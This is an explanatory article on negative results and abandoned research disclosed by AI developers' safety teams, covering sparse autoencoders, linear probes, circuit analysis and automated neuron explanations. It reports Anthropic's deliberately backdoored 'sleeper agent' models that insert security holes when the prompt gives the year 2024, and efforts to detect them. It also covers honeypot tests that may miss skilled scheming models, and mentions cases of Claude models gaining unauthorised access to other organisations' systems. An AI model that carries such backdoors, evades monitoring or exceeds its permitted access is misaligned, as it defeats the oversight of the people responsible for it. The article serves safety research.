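# Negative results and abandoned research directions disclosed by AI developers' safety teams

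## What counts as a disclosed negative result

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a method for interpreting a language model's internal activations, had performed worse than a far simpler method in a practical test. The team had worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and said it would work on them less for the time being.

Safety researchers at companies that build large AI models occasionally disclose that a method did worse than they had hoped, that they have cut back a line of work, or that a safeguard already in use has a known weakness. The best-documented example is the post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Scientists in general tend to leave results that contradict their original hypothesis unpublished, a pattern that Theodore Sterling named publication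 bias in 1959, according to *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017). In AI safety, an unpublished failure can have worse consequences than duplicated effort, because another company may be relying on the same method to catch a dangerous model.

### The teams and where they publish

Nearly all the cases come from three developers. At Google DeepMind, the main group is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team as working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) An earlier summary, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), lists subteams for mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what a model computes internally) and scalable oversight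 (looking for ways weaker judges can supervise stronger systems).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment team, an Interpretability team and a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests models to learn what they can do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has Alignment and Safety Systems teams, though *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, describes safety research as work that many teams share.

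These groups write research papers, and their companies issue system cards, which accompany new models and describe how they were tested. But much of what the groups disclose about negative results appears in less formal publications. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is for research notes and early findings that the team does not think "warrant a full publication". OpenAI describes its alignment blog as a lab notebook. In a forum post, *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the company's Alignment team explained that much of its safety research had been too short or informal for the main company blog and had nowhere else to be published. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that colleagues there mostly posted such material directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where AI safety researchers read each other's work.

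Negative results that a team reports informally tend to be weaker evidence than those in papers, because they have usually been checked less and may come from small experiments. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first batch of short write-ups, including negative results, in April 2024, it said it expected some of them to be wrong and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

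### Three kinds of disclosure

A *negative result* is a finding that a method did not do what its users hoped, or did no better than a simpler one. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) define the term formally in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. Their null hypothesis is that the proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. If the experiment cannot reject that hypothesis, the result is negative. Their definition covers both new methods that fail to beat old ones and established methods that turn out worse than expected.

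The definition must be somewhat broader for safety work. Predictive performance is often irrelevant, since a safety method may be meant to remove a behaviour or help a judge, and sometimes there is no rival method to compare it with. A method that fails its own developers' test therefore counts too. The definition must also exclude weak experiments, because a small enough study will fail to reject almost any null hypothesis. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* distinguishes a negative result from no result.

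A small example dates from April 2024. Anthropic's interpretability team had proposed a new technique for training sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team replicated it and found that it performed worse than the technique it was meant to replace. They improved it until the two performed about equally, but kept the old one as their default.

A *deprioritisation* is a team's public statement that it has reduced or ended a line of work. It concerns how the team allocates people and computing time. The team may still think the work has value, and often says so.

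An *admitted limit* is a team's statement that a method it still uses will fail in some circumstances. Google DeepMind, for example, runs honeypot evaluations, which place a model in realistic situations drawn from actual use and give it an opportunity to commit sabotage. Shah and Farquhar write that these tests will probably not catch very competent schemers, meaning models that hide their aims skilfully, but may catch early and clumsier ones, so the team keeps using them. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* allows for a "slightly more liberal definition" of negative results that includes such limitations and flaws. Putting them in the stricter category, however, would obscure the difference between a method that misses some cases and one that does no better than chance.

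Negative results and deprioritisations are distinct, because teams sometimes continue work that has failed and drop work for reasons other than failure. Google DeepMind, for example, continued its work on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, after a negative result. In 2024 Shah and colleagues reported that when the debaters knew nothing that the judge did not, weak judges who saw the debates did no better than weak judges who saw none. By July 2026 the oversight group was putting most of its effort into experiments on debate. It has not published those later experiments, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether continuing was worthwhile.

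The same 2024 summary contains the reverse case. The team had studied "grokking", in which a neural network that already does nearly perfectly on its training examples suddenly improves on new ones after much further training. The team reported that the study went well and that its explanation of grokking correctly predicted several new phenomena. But its larger hope, that understanding how training unfolds would make models safer, mostly wasn't realised. The team decided not to invest more in this "science of deep learning" because it had more promising things to do. It published no failed test, and it said it would still love to see others study the subject.

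A failed test may only partly explain a cutback reported in the same document. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own experiment was disheartening but would not have been enough to change course without similar findings from other groups. They also said they would keep sparse autoencoders in their toolkit. Because one post can contain a negative result, a deprioritisation and several admitted limits, the labels apply to individual statements rather than whole documents.

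### Exclusions

Security incidents, dropped policy commitments and criticism by former staff fall outside these categories. A negative result describes how a research method performed. Anthropic has published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it describes what the models did. A dropped policy commitment is a company's decision about its own conduct rather than an experimental result. Criticism by former staff may well be accurate, but the team itself has not disclosed it.

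Tests by outside researchers are not disclosures either. They matter as evidence on whether a team read its own results correctly.

### Activations, directions and probes

Many of the cases turn on a handful of ideas from machine learning, none of which needs more than school arithmetic.

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, converts them into numbers, and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, with thousands of numbers per list in a large model. These numbers are the model's *activations*. They are like subtotals in a long calculation, except that nobody decided in advance what each one should represent.

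Just as two numbers fix a point on graph paper, a list of several thousand activations fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A *direction* in that activation space is an arrow. Multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the arrow and adding up the products gives the point's distance along the arrow, up to a fixed scale. If texts about crime land far along an arrow and other texts do not, the arrow is a crude detector of texts about crime.

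A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that works in this way. Its score for a text is

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b,$$

where the $h$'s are the activations, the $w$'s make up the direction, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the cut-off. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for networks that recognise images. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at each layer and took care that the fitting never altered the network, so that the probes worked like thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In one well-known network, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of images, and a probe at the last of the layers they measured misclassified 31%. Deeper layers had put the same information into a form that a weighted sum could pick out. A probe's success shows that the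 information is there to read, which does not establish that the model makes any use of it.

### Training sets, test sets and AUROC

The usual way to choose the $w$'s is to learn them from labelled examples, the *training set*. In an invented model with only two activations per prompt, two harmful training prompts give the activations (4, 1) and (2, 1), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (3, 1) for the harmful pair and (1, 2) for the harmless pair. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1), so the probe's score for any prompt is twice the first activation minus the second.

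A classifier can score well on its training set by relying on accidental features of those examples, so researchers also test it on a *test set*, which comes from the same source but is kept out of training. They often add *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, which comes from a different source and gives a better idea of how a detector would perform in real use. The scores below are invented for the probe just described, and the OOD data consists of harmful requests disguised as role play.

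| Examples | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 7, 3 | 1, −1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Test set | 5, 3, 1 | 2, 0, −1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| OOD data | 2, −1 | 1, 0 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the *AUROC*, the measure that most papers on probes report. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, here a harmful prompt, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. In the test set, three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs. The probe gets one pair wrong, because the harmful prompt with score 1 falls below the harmless prompt with score 2, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Random guessing gives 0.5, which is also the invented probe's AUROC on the disguised requests. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic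 curve". The curve plots the share of positives that a detector catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves.

Because AUROC covers all possible cut-offs at once, it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. Google's *Classification*, a page from its machine-learning teaching material, recommends AUROC for comparing models as long as the data are roughly balanced between positives and negatives, but real traffic seldom is. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 99 of them while flagging 1% of the rest. The probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and its AUROC could still be above 0.99.

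A probe that does worse on out-of-distribution data than on its test set has usually learned a spurious correlation. Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a probe can learn from its training set: noise, which is peculiar to those examples and already fails on the test set; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original source but break when the source changes; and true signal, which holds everywhere. In an early version of their data, all the harmful prompts were instructions and only the harmless set included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks.

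### Baselines

A method's score means little without the score of a simpler or standard method, called the *baseline*, for comparison. Whether a result is positive or negative often depends on whether the team tried hard to find a good baseline.

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, from April 2024, shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. Anthropic had deliberately trained "sleeper agent" models, including one kind that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Safety training had failed to remove such behaviour reliably, which was itself a negative result. The researchers then tested whether they could detect the behaviour from the models' activations. They fed a model two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes".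 They recorded the activations at the final token of each text, subtracted one set from the other, and used the difference as a direction. On coding questions the model had never seen, that direction separated prompts that would trigger sabotage from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

Because two texts are a very small training set, the researchers suspected that their result might be misleading. They ran the same procedure on a model without the sleeper-agent training and found no separation, as expected. They then tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Picking out that direction required the test answers, so it was not a practical alternative to the probe, but its score showed that the task was easy. The difference between "about to sabotage" and "not about to sabotage" was so prominent in these models' activations that many methods would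 have found it. The researchers acknowledged that this prominence might be a by-product of how they had built the models. They described it as an "important open question" whether probes would catch a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

They ended by predicting that classifiers built on the entries of a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder might be more robust, more general and easier to train than the probe.

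## Reverse-engineering neurons and circuits

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, researchers tried to explain language models through the models' own components. Two projects at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, all published in 2023, took this approach and only partly succeeded.

Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe the algorithm a network has learned, ideally precisely enough to write it out as a program. This is more ambitious than training a probe, which can find information in a model's activations but can't show how the model arrived at it. To learn how, researchers usually look for a *circuit*, a set of components that together perform one task. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hoped that examining a model's full reasoning would help catch a model that behaves well only to conceal its intentions.

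The layers of these models contain two kinds of component. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. *MLP layers* (short for multilayer perceptron) process the numbers at each token separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, much as a linear probe does, then outputs the sum if it is positive and roughly zero if it is negative. Heads and MLP layers both add their outputs to a running total, which later layers take as input.

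### Superposition

Reverse-engineering would be much easier if each neuron stood for one concept. This seems to be rare in language models, where many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated a possible cause in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network exhibits *superposition* when it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which it can do by giving the concepts partly overlapping directions.

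Suppose a network has only two activations in which to represent three concepts: baseball, cooking and law. It can assign them three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{baseball} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{cooking} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{law} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If a text involves several of the concepts, the network adds their arrows together. To recover a concept, it computes how far the activations extend along that concept's arrow, as a probe would, and sets any negative result to zero.

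| Concepts in the text | Activations | Baseball reading | Cooking reading | Law reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Law | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseball and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out, so the arrangement is useful only if the concepts seldom occur together. It also makes the individual activations hard to interpret. The first activation is 1 for baseball and −0.5 for cooking and law, so someone who studied it alone could not tell cooking from law.

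Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were common, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it stored four features in opposing pairs. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

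Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron doesn't settle the question either, because it may have other causes, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published "Fact Finding", five posts on its attempt to study superposition in a real language model. Facts seemed a promising subject because there are always more to learn, so training should favour compressing them.

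The Google DeepMind team chose Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave it a completed example about golf, followed by a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, so the model has to combine the two. The test set contained 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model had given the correct sport more than 50% probability for each of them.

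The researchers used activation patching to work backwards from the model's answer. They ran the model on one athlete, replaced a single component's output with the output it had produced for an athlete in a different sport, and measured how much the answer changed. Only a few components had much direct effect, including several attention heads that copied information from the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport must already have been present at that token. The most important head was in layer 16. When the researchers replaced everything from that layer onwards with a linear probe built from the head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

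They then applied the same probe to earlier layers. By layer 6, it already gave the right sport for about 90% of the athletes. Accuracy changed little when they deleted the text before the name or replaced the outputs of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with their averages. With both simplifications, the probe was still right 85% of the time at layer 6.

The model's first two layers, numbered 0 and 1, did little more than combine the parts of the name. For two-token names, the researchers could replace these two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. So the model looked up the sport in MLP layers 2 to 6, and the researchers still had to explain how the roughly 50,000 neurons in those layers did it.

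### Two hypotheses about the lookup

Adding up evidence from each token would not work. If "Michael" and "Jordan" both counted towards basketball, and "Tim" and "Duncan" did too, then an invented Michael Duncan would be classified as a basketball player. The network needs to detect combinations of tokens. A single neuron can do that by adding 1 for each matching token, subtracting 1, and passing on only positive results. Michael Jordan then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and Michael Smith gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

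Google DeepMind's simplest hypothesis, which it called "single-step detokenization", was that many neurons of this kind worked in parallel, each detecting combinations of tokens and producing every fact the model had stored about the person. This would mean that the five layers do not depend on one another. But when the researchers cut the connections between pairs of layers, performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut those leading out of layer 2.

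The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a given person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete and disabled the neurons one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The one moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

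A more intricate test asked where the combining took place. For a neuron with average activation $a$, the researchers calculated

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael, other surname}) - a(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + a(\text{neither}).$$

A neuron that responds only to the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that only adds evidence from the two tokens scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Among the neurons that fed the answer directly, the median neuron produced only about 23% of its score itself. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had done most of the combining. The researchers thought this was strong evidence against single-step detokenization, although they warned that the experiment involved many subjective choices.

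They turned to a two-stage hypothesis called "hash and lookup". The early layers would scramble each name into a code almost perpendicular to the code for every other name, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer looked alike. Later layers would then match codes to sports. The results were mixed. The early layers did break up the simple sum of first name and surname, as the hypothesis predicted. However, a probe for the athlete's sport grew more accurate fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. If the early layers only scrambled names, the probe should have found no trace of the sport until the lookup began. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do.

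The researchers found a flaw in one experiment that had looked encouraging. They had identified a neuron in layer 5 that responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, with an AUROC of about 0.89. To test whether it relied on information specific to each player, they removed from each athlete's activations every direction that the other athletes' activations spanned, and gave the neuron the remainder. Its AUROC fell to about 0.60, still significantly better than chance. But because the activations are noisy, the procedure might not have removed everything the players had in common, so either player-specific information or leftover shared information could explain the result. The team published the experiment anyway, as a lesson for others.

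The baseball neuron was the most intelligible part of the network, and disabling it made the model worse at recognising baseball players. But it probably did not represent only baseball, since on Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

The strict version of the hash and lookup hypothesis was false, and the researchers had not really expected it to be true. A looser version, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but retain some information about the sport, fitted their evidence but was extremely hard to falsify, which limits how much it explains. Google DeepMind concluded that it had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of its goal.

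### Memorised facts

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind considered whether there had been anything to find. It defined pure memorisation as a task in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing which basketball team LeBron James plays for tells you very little about Donovan Mitchell's team. The opposite is a task with a general rule that a model can learn from some examples and apply to others.

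Explaining a circuit means finding intermediate steps that make sense on their own. In an image classifier, a neuron might detect vertical edges, which are useful for recognising many different objects. Pure memorisation, such as recalling which sport each athlete plays, has no such steps. If a property shared by many athletes determined their sport, a model could use it to predict the sport of an athlete it had never encountered, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. Shared properties that don't determine the sport, such as having the first name George, may well appear in the activations, but they don't explain the answer.

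The only remaining description of each neuron is a list of values, one for each name, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. The network's output is a sum of such lists. This description is exact and always available, but it is no simpler than a table of athletes and their sports.

The argument is persuasive for the idealised case, where it nearly follows from the definitions. It is weaker for the athletes, because some surnames hint at the sport and a name's origin may too. The team therefore classed many factual tasks as "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are similar, since adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. A circuit might explain the rule-like part of such a task, but the exceptions would still be a lookup table. The post also left open other kinds of explanation, such as tracing an answer to the training data that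 produced it.

The opening post said that the team had also studied a cleaner case, training small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, and had found them no easier to interpret. Although the series was largely about a failure, its fourth post did not report these experiments, the failed ones that bore most directly on its main argument. A reader who noticed the omission said the team had explained privately that it left them out because the results were uniformly negative.

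The team said it had essentially given up after six or seven months of full-time work. It recommended treating the lookup as a black box and studying its output. It also counted the failure as evidence against reverse-engineering whole models, a goal it later moved away from, though it still thought partial explanations could be useful for safety. Neel Nanda, who led the project, wrote in a later comment that trying to reverse-engineer facts in superposition had been a good idea at the time, but that he considered the results "fairly negative". He thought they had improved his later research by turning him away from more ambitious interpretability, but he was less sure that they had influenced anyone else.

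### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

If memorisation was the obstacle, a task with a clear rule should have been easier to explain. Lieberum and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had studied such a task a few months earlier in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model much larger than those used in most earlier circuit research. Using multiple-choice questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, they examined how the model got from the correct answer to its letter, not how it identified the correct answer. This step is harder for language models than it sounds. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while the large one chose it 68% of the time.

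Activation patching and related techniques worked at this scale. The researchers identified 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) that accounted for 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct letter. Transplanting the outputs of all 45 from one question to another also transferred most of the model's performance. The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which picked out the label of the correct answer and copied it to the output.

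To explain how these heads chose a label, Lieberum and colleagues first showed that three dimensions were enough to represent the information the heads used to tell the labels apart. They guessed that this information was each label's position in the list, so a head that received a signal for "second item" would select whichever label came second. If they were right, the labels themselves should not matter, so they tested the guess by changing the labels.

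Changing the punctuation between the answers or deleting the introduction to the question made no significant difference. But when A, B, C and D were replaced with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the right answer. So part of the mechanism represented position in a list, whatever the letters, and part was specific to A, B, C and D. A test with answers numbered 1 to 4 was inconclusive, because Chinchilla itself did the task poorly and the heads seemed not to contribute at all.

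The researchers wrote a short program describing the heads, but said that the names they had given its variables were only correct "to a first approximation". The missing detail would probably determine how the heads behaved on unusual inputs, such as answers labelled 1, 2, C and D. They had also expected little superposition in such a narrow task, but the mechanism was still messy, so superposition was probably not the only obstacle. The analysis had taken a great deal of manual work, and they urged others to automate it.

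### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI had already tried automation. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

The researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and asked what the neuron responded to. They then gave GPT-4 the explanation without the activations and asked it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1. The researchers also devised a stricter test, described in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), in which they put the predicted activations into the model and measured how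 much its output changed. This test was expensive to run, so they relied mostly on the correlation.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but "the vast majority" scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method also worked less well on larger models, a problem because OpenAI eventually wanted to use it on its largest ones. The company presented the work as a starting point and released all the explanations so that others could improve on them.

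Outsiders could also use the open data to check the successes. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose explanations scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded 64% of the time to text that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the cases in which the neurons responded.

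The scoring method partly explains the gap. It tested each explanation on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and an explanation that says "2000 and 2001". The wrong explanation can get a perfect score unless "2001" appears in one of the random passages. OpenAI had warned that the explanations described correlations and might fail on unfamiliar text.

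Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations suggested. For a neuron that supposedly represented years, for example, they could have the model complete "The year after 2023 is" while substituting the activation the neuron had produced for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested played such a role, and suggested that the important structure probably lay in patterns spread across many neurons.

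One of OpenAI's own experiments supported this. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, individual neurons had an average score of 0.147. The researchers then took random directions in that layer's activation space and repeatedly adjusted each one to better fit GPT-4's explanation of it. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions averaged 0.718. The comparison is biased toward the directions because the procedure searched for high scores, but it suggested that the activations contained far more explainable structure than could be seen in individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders could find thousands of such directions without researchers deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers could then label the directions with much the same explanation method, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes of later work on Claude.

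## Sparse autoencoders: the test that Google DeepMind reported in 2025

Researchers who know which directions a model uses for its concepts can read those concepts off its activations, as in the invented example of baseball, cooking and law. In a real model nobody knows the directions, so researchers train a small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to look for them in the activations, without labelled examples.

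In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In August it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of language models that anyone can download. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gemma Scope* that the project took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and that they saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations. In March 2025, the team announced that it was moving away from this kind of work.

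### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE works on the activations at one place in a model, such as the running total after a particular layer. For each token these activations form a list $x$ of $n$ numbers. An *encoder* converts $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and a *decoder* tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

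Each number in $f$ is the value of one *latent*. The encoder computes it much as a linear probe computes a score, and the function $\sigma$ then sets low results to zero. On the decoder's side, each latent has a direction $d_i$, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies every direction by its latent's value and adds them up:

$$\hat{x} = f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_Md_M + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

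The $M$ directions make up the SAE's dictionary. Gemma Scope's dictionaries ranged from about 16,000 to about a million latents. Lieberum and colleagues preferred the word "latent" to "feature" because a direction an SAE learns may not be one of the model's own concepts.

With so many directions to choose from, an SAE could rebuild the activations in countless ways, and most would use thousands of latents at once and explain nothing. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

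$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty. In Gemma Scope, $S(f)$ is the number of nonzero latents, so each one adds $\lambda$ to the loss.

In an invented example, an SAE has two activations and three latents: cooking, with direction (1, 0); chemistry, with direction (0, 1); and fermentation, with direction (0.6, 0.8). A token has the activations (3.2, 3.9), and $\lambda$ is 1.

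| Latents in use | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25.45 | 0 | 25.45 |
| Chemistry at 3.9 | (0, 3.9) | 10.24 | 1 | 11.24 |
| Cooking at 3.2, chemistry at 3.9 | (3.2, 3.9) | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Fermentation at 5.04 | (3.02, 4.03) | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |

Fermentation alone has the lowest loss, although cooking and chemistry together would reproduce the activations exactly. At a $\lambda$ of 0.01, cooking and chemistry together would have the lowest loss, at 0.02 compared with 0.06 for fermentation alone.

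The encoder has to make this choice in a single step. Suppose its weights for each latent are that latent's own direction, with no added constants. The weighted sums are 3.2 for cooking, 3.9 for chemistry and 5.04 for fermentation. In Gemma Scope, $\sigma$ is JumpReLU, which sets any sum below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If all three thresholds are 4.5, only fermentation stays above zero. With the same thresholds, the activations (5, 0) turn on only cooking, and (0, 5) turn on only chemistry.

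Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values instead of the number of latents in use. Training adjusts a network by following slopes, and a count has no slope because it changes in jumps. But penalising the sum also pushes down the values of latents that should be active. In the example, fermentation would settle at 4.54 instead of 5.04, because lowering it reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe this effect, called shrinkage, and a way to avoid it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. For JumpReLU, a later remedy, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimated the missing slope from cases close to the threshold, which let them penalise the count directly, as described in *Jumping Ahead*. Both methods improved the trade-off between the number of latents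 in use and the accuracy of the reconstruction.

Sparsity causes two problems even in a well-trained SAE. The fermentation latent misses the true activations by (0.18, −0.13), so the reconstruction loses anything the model may have stored in that small remainder. The cooking latent also stays at zero on a text that is partly about cooking, so a search for such texts using that latent would miss this one. Researchers call this second problem *feature absorption* because the more specific latent has absorbed the role of the general one.

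### No answer key

Anyone can check the fermentation example because its concepts are given. There is no such list for a real language model, so nobody can check whether an SAE's dictionary is correct.

Researchers have instead measured the reconstruction error, the number of latents in use, and how easily a person or a language model can explain what a latent responds to. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in *Gemma Scope* that researchers had not agreed on which measures to trust. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already warned in their paper on gated SAEs that an SAE could score well on error and sparsity and still be useless for interpretability.

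Scores for how explainable the latents are can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents represent specific pairs of neighbouring tokens, while a few that nobody can interpret do most of the reconstruction on any given text. The average latent would still be easy to explain. The team recommended also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

Some latents in the team's SAEs were active on more than 10% of tokens and often seemed to mean nothing. The usual penalty does not discourage this, since it depends only on the average frequency across latents. One latent active on 20% of tokens and nine that are never active receive the same total penalty as ten latents active on 2% each. In a side experiment, the team added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. This largely removed the very frequent latents and made the reconstructions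 only slightly worse. But without a known set of correct features to compare against, Smith and colleagues could not tell whether they had built a better SAE. The frequent latents might have represented something real, or the new penalty might merely have split each of them into several equally obscure ones.

The team was confident that SAEs found something real, because the latents had far more structure than chance would produce. But when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, many of the latents that activate have no clear explanation. The team had come to doubt that current SAEs were close to finding a model's true concepts, and was unsure whether such a set of concepts existed.

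The team could still ask whether SAEs were useful. Catching a model that pretends to share its developers' aims might require only a decent approximation of what the model computes. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with problems of that kind, they should already make something newly possible. So they looked for a *downstream task*, one that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They wanted a task that had objectively measurable results, mattered to other people, and gave SAEs a plausible advantage. Ideally, SAEs would beat a good baseline, but coming close to it in a clearly different way would also count in their favour.

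The researchers tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Gemma Scope* had listed detecting jailbreaks, with a fair baseline for comparison, first among the real-world tasks on which SAEs might prove useful.

### The case for a sparse probe

The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations. Researchers call such a probe *dense*, because it gives a weight to every one of the thousands of activations. Its rival was a *k-sparse probe*, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define as a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero weights. They had applied such probes to individual neurons. Google DeepMind applied them to an SAE's latents:

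$$s = \sum_{i \in I} w_i f_i + b, \qquad |I| \le k,$$

where $I$ is the set of latents that the probe may use. With $k = 1$, the probe watches a single latent and flags a prompt when that latent is high enough (or low enough).

Trying every possible set of 20 latents from a dictionary of thousands is out of the question, so the team used two shortcuts. One was to rank the latents by the difference between their average values on harmful and harmless training prompts,

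$$D_i = \left|\,\bar{f}_i^{\text{ harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{ harmless}}\,\right|,$$

and keep the top $k$. A latent that averages 2.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones has a difference of 2.0, which puts it ahead of one that averages 3.0 and 2.2. The other shortcut was to train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that drove most of its weights to zero, and then retrain it without the penalty on the latents that remained. The two methods gave similar results.

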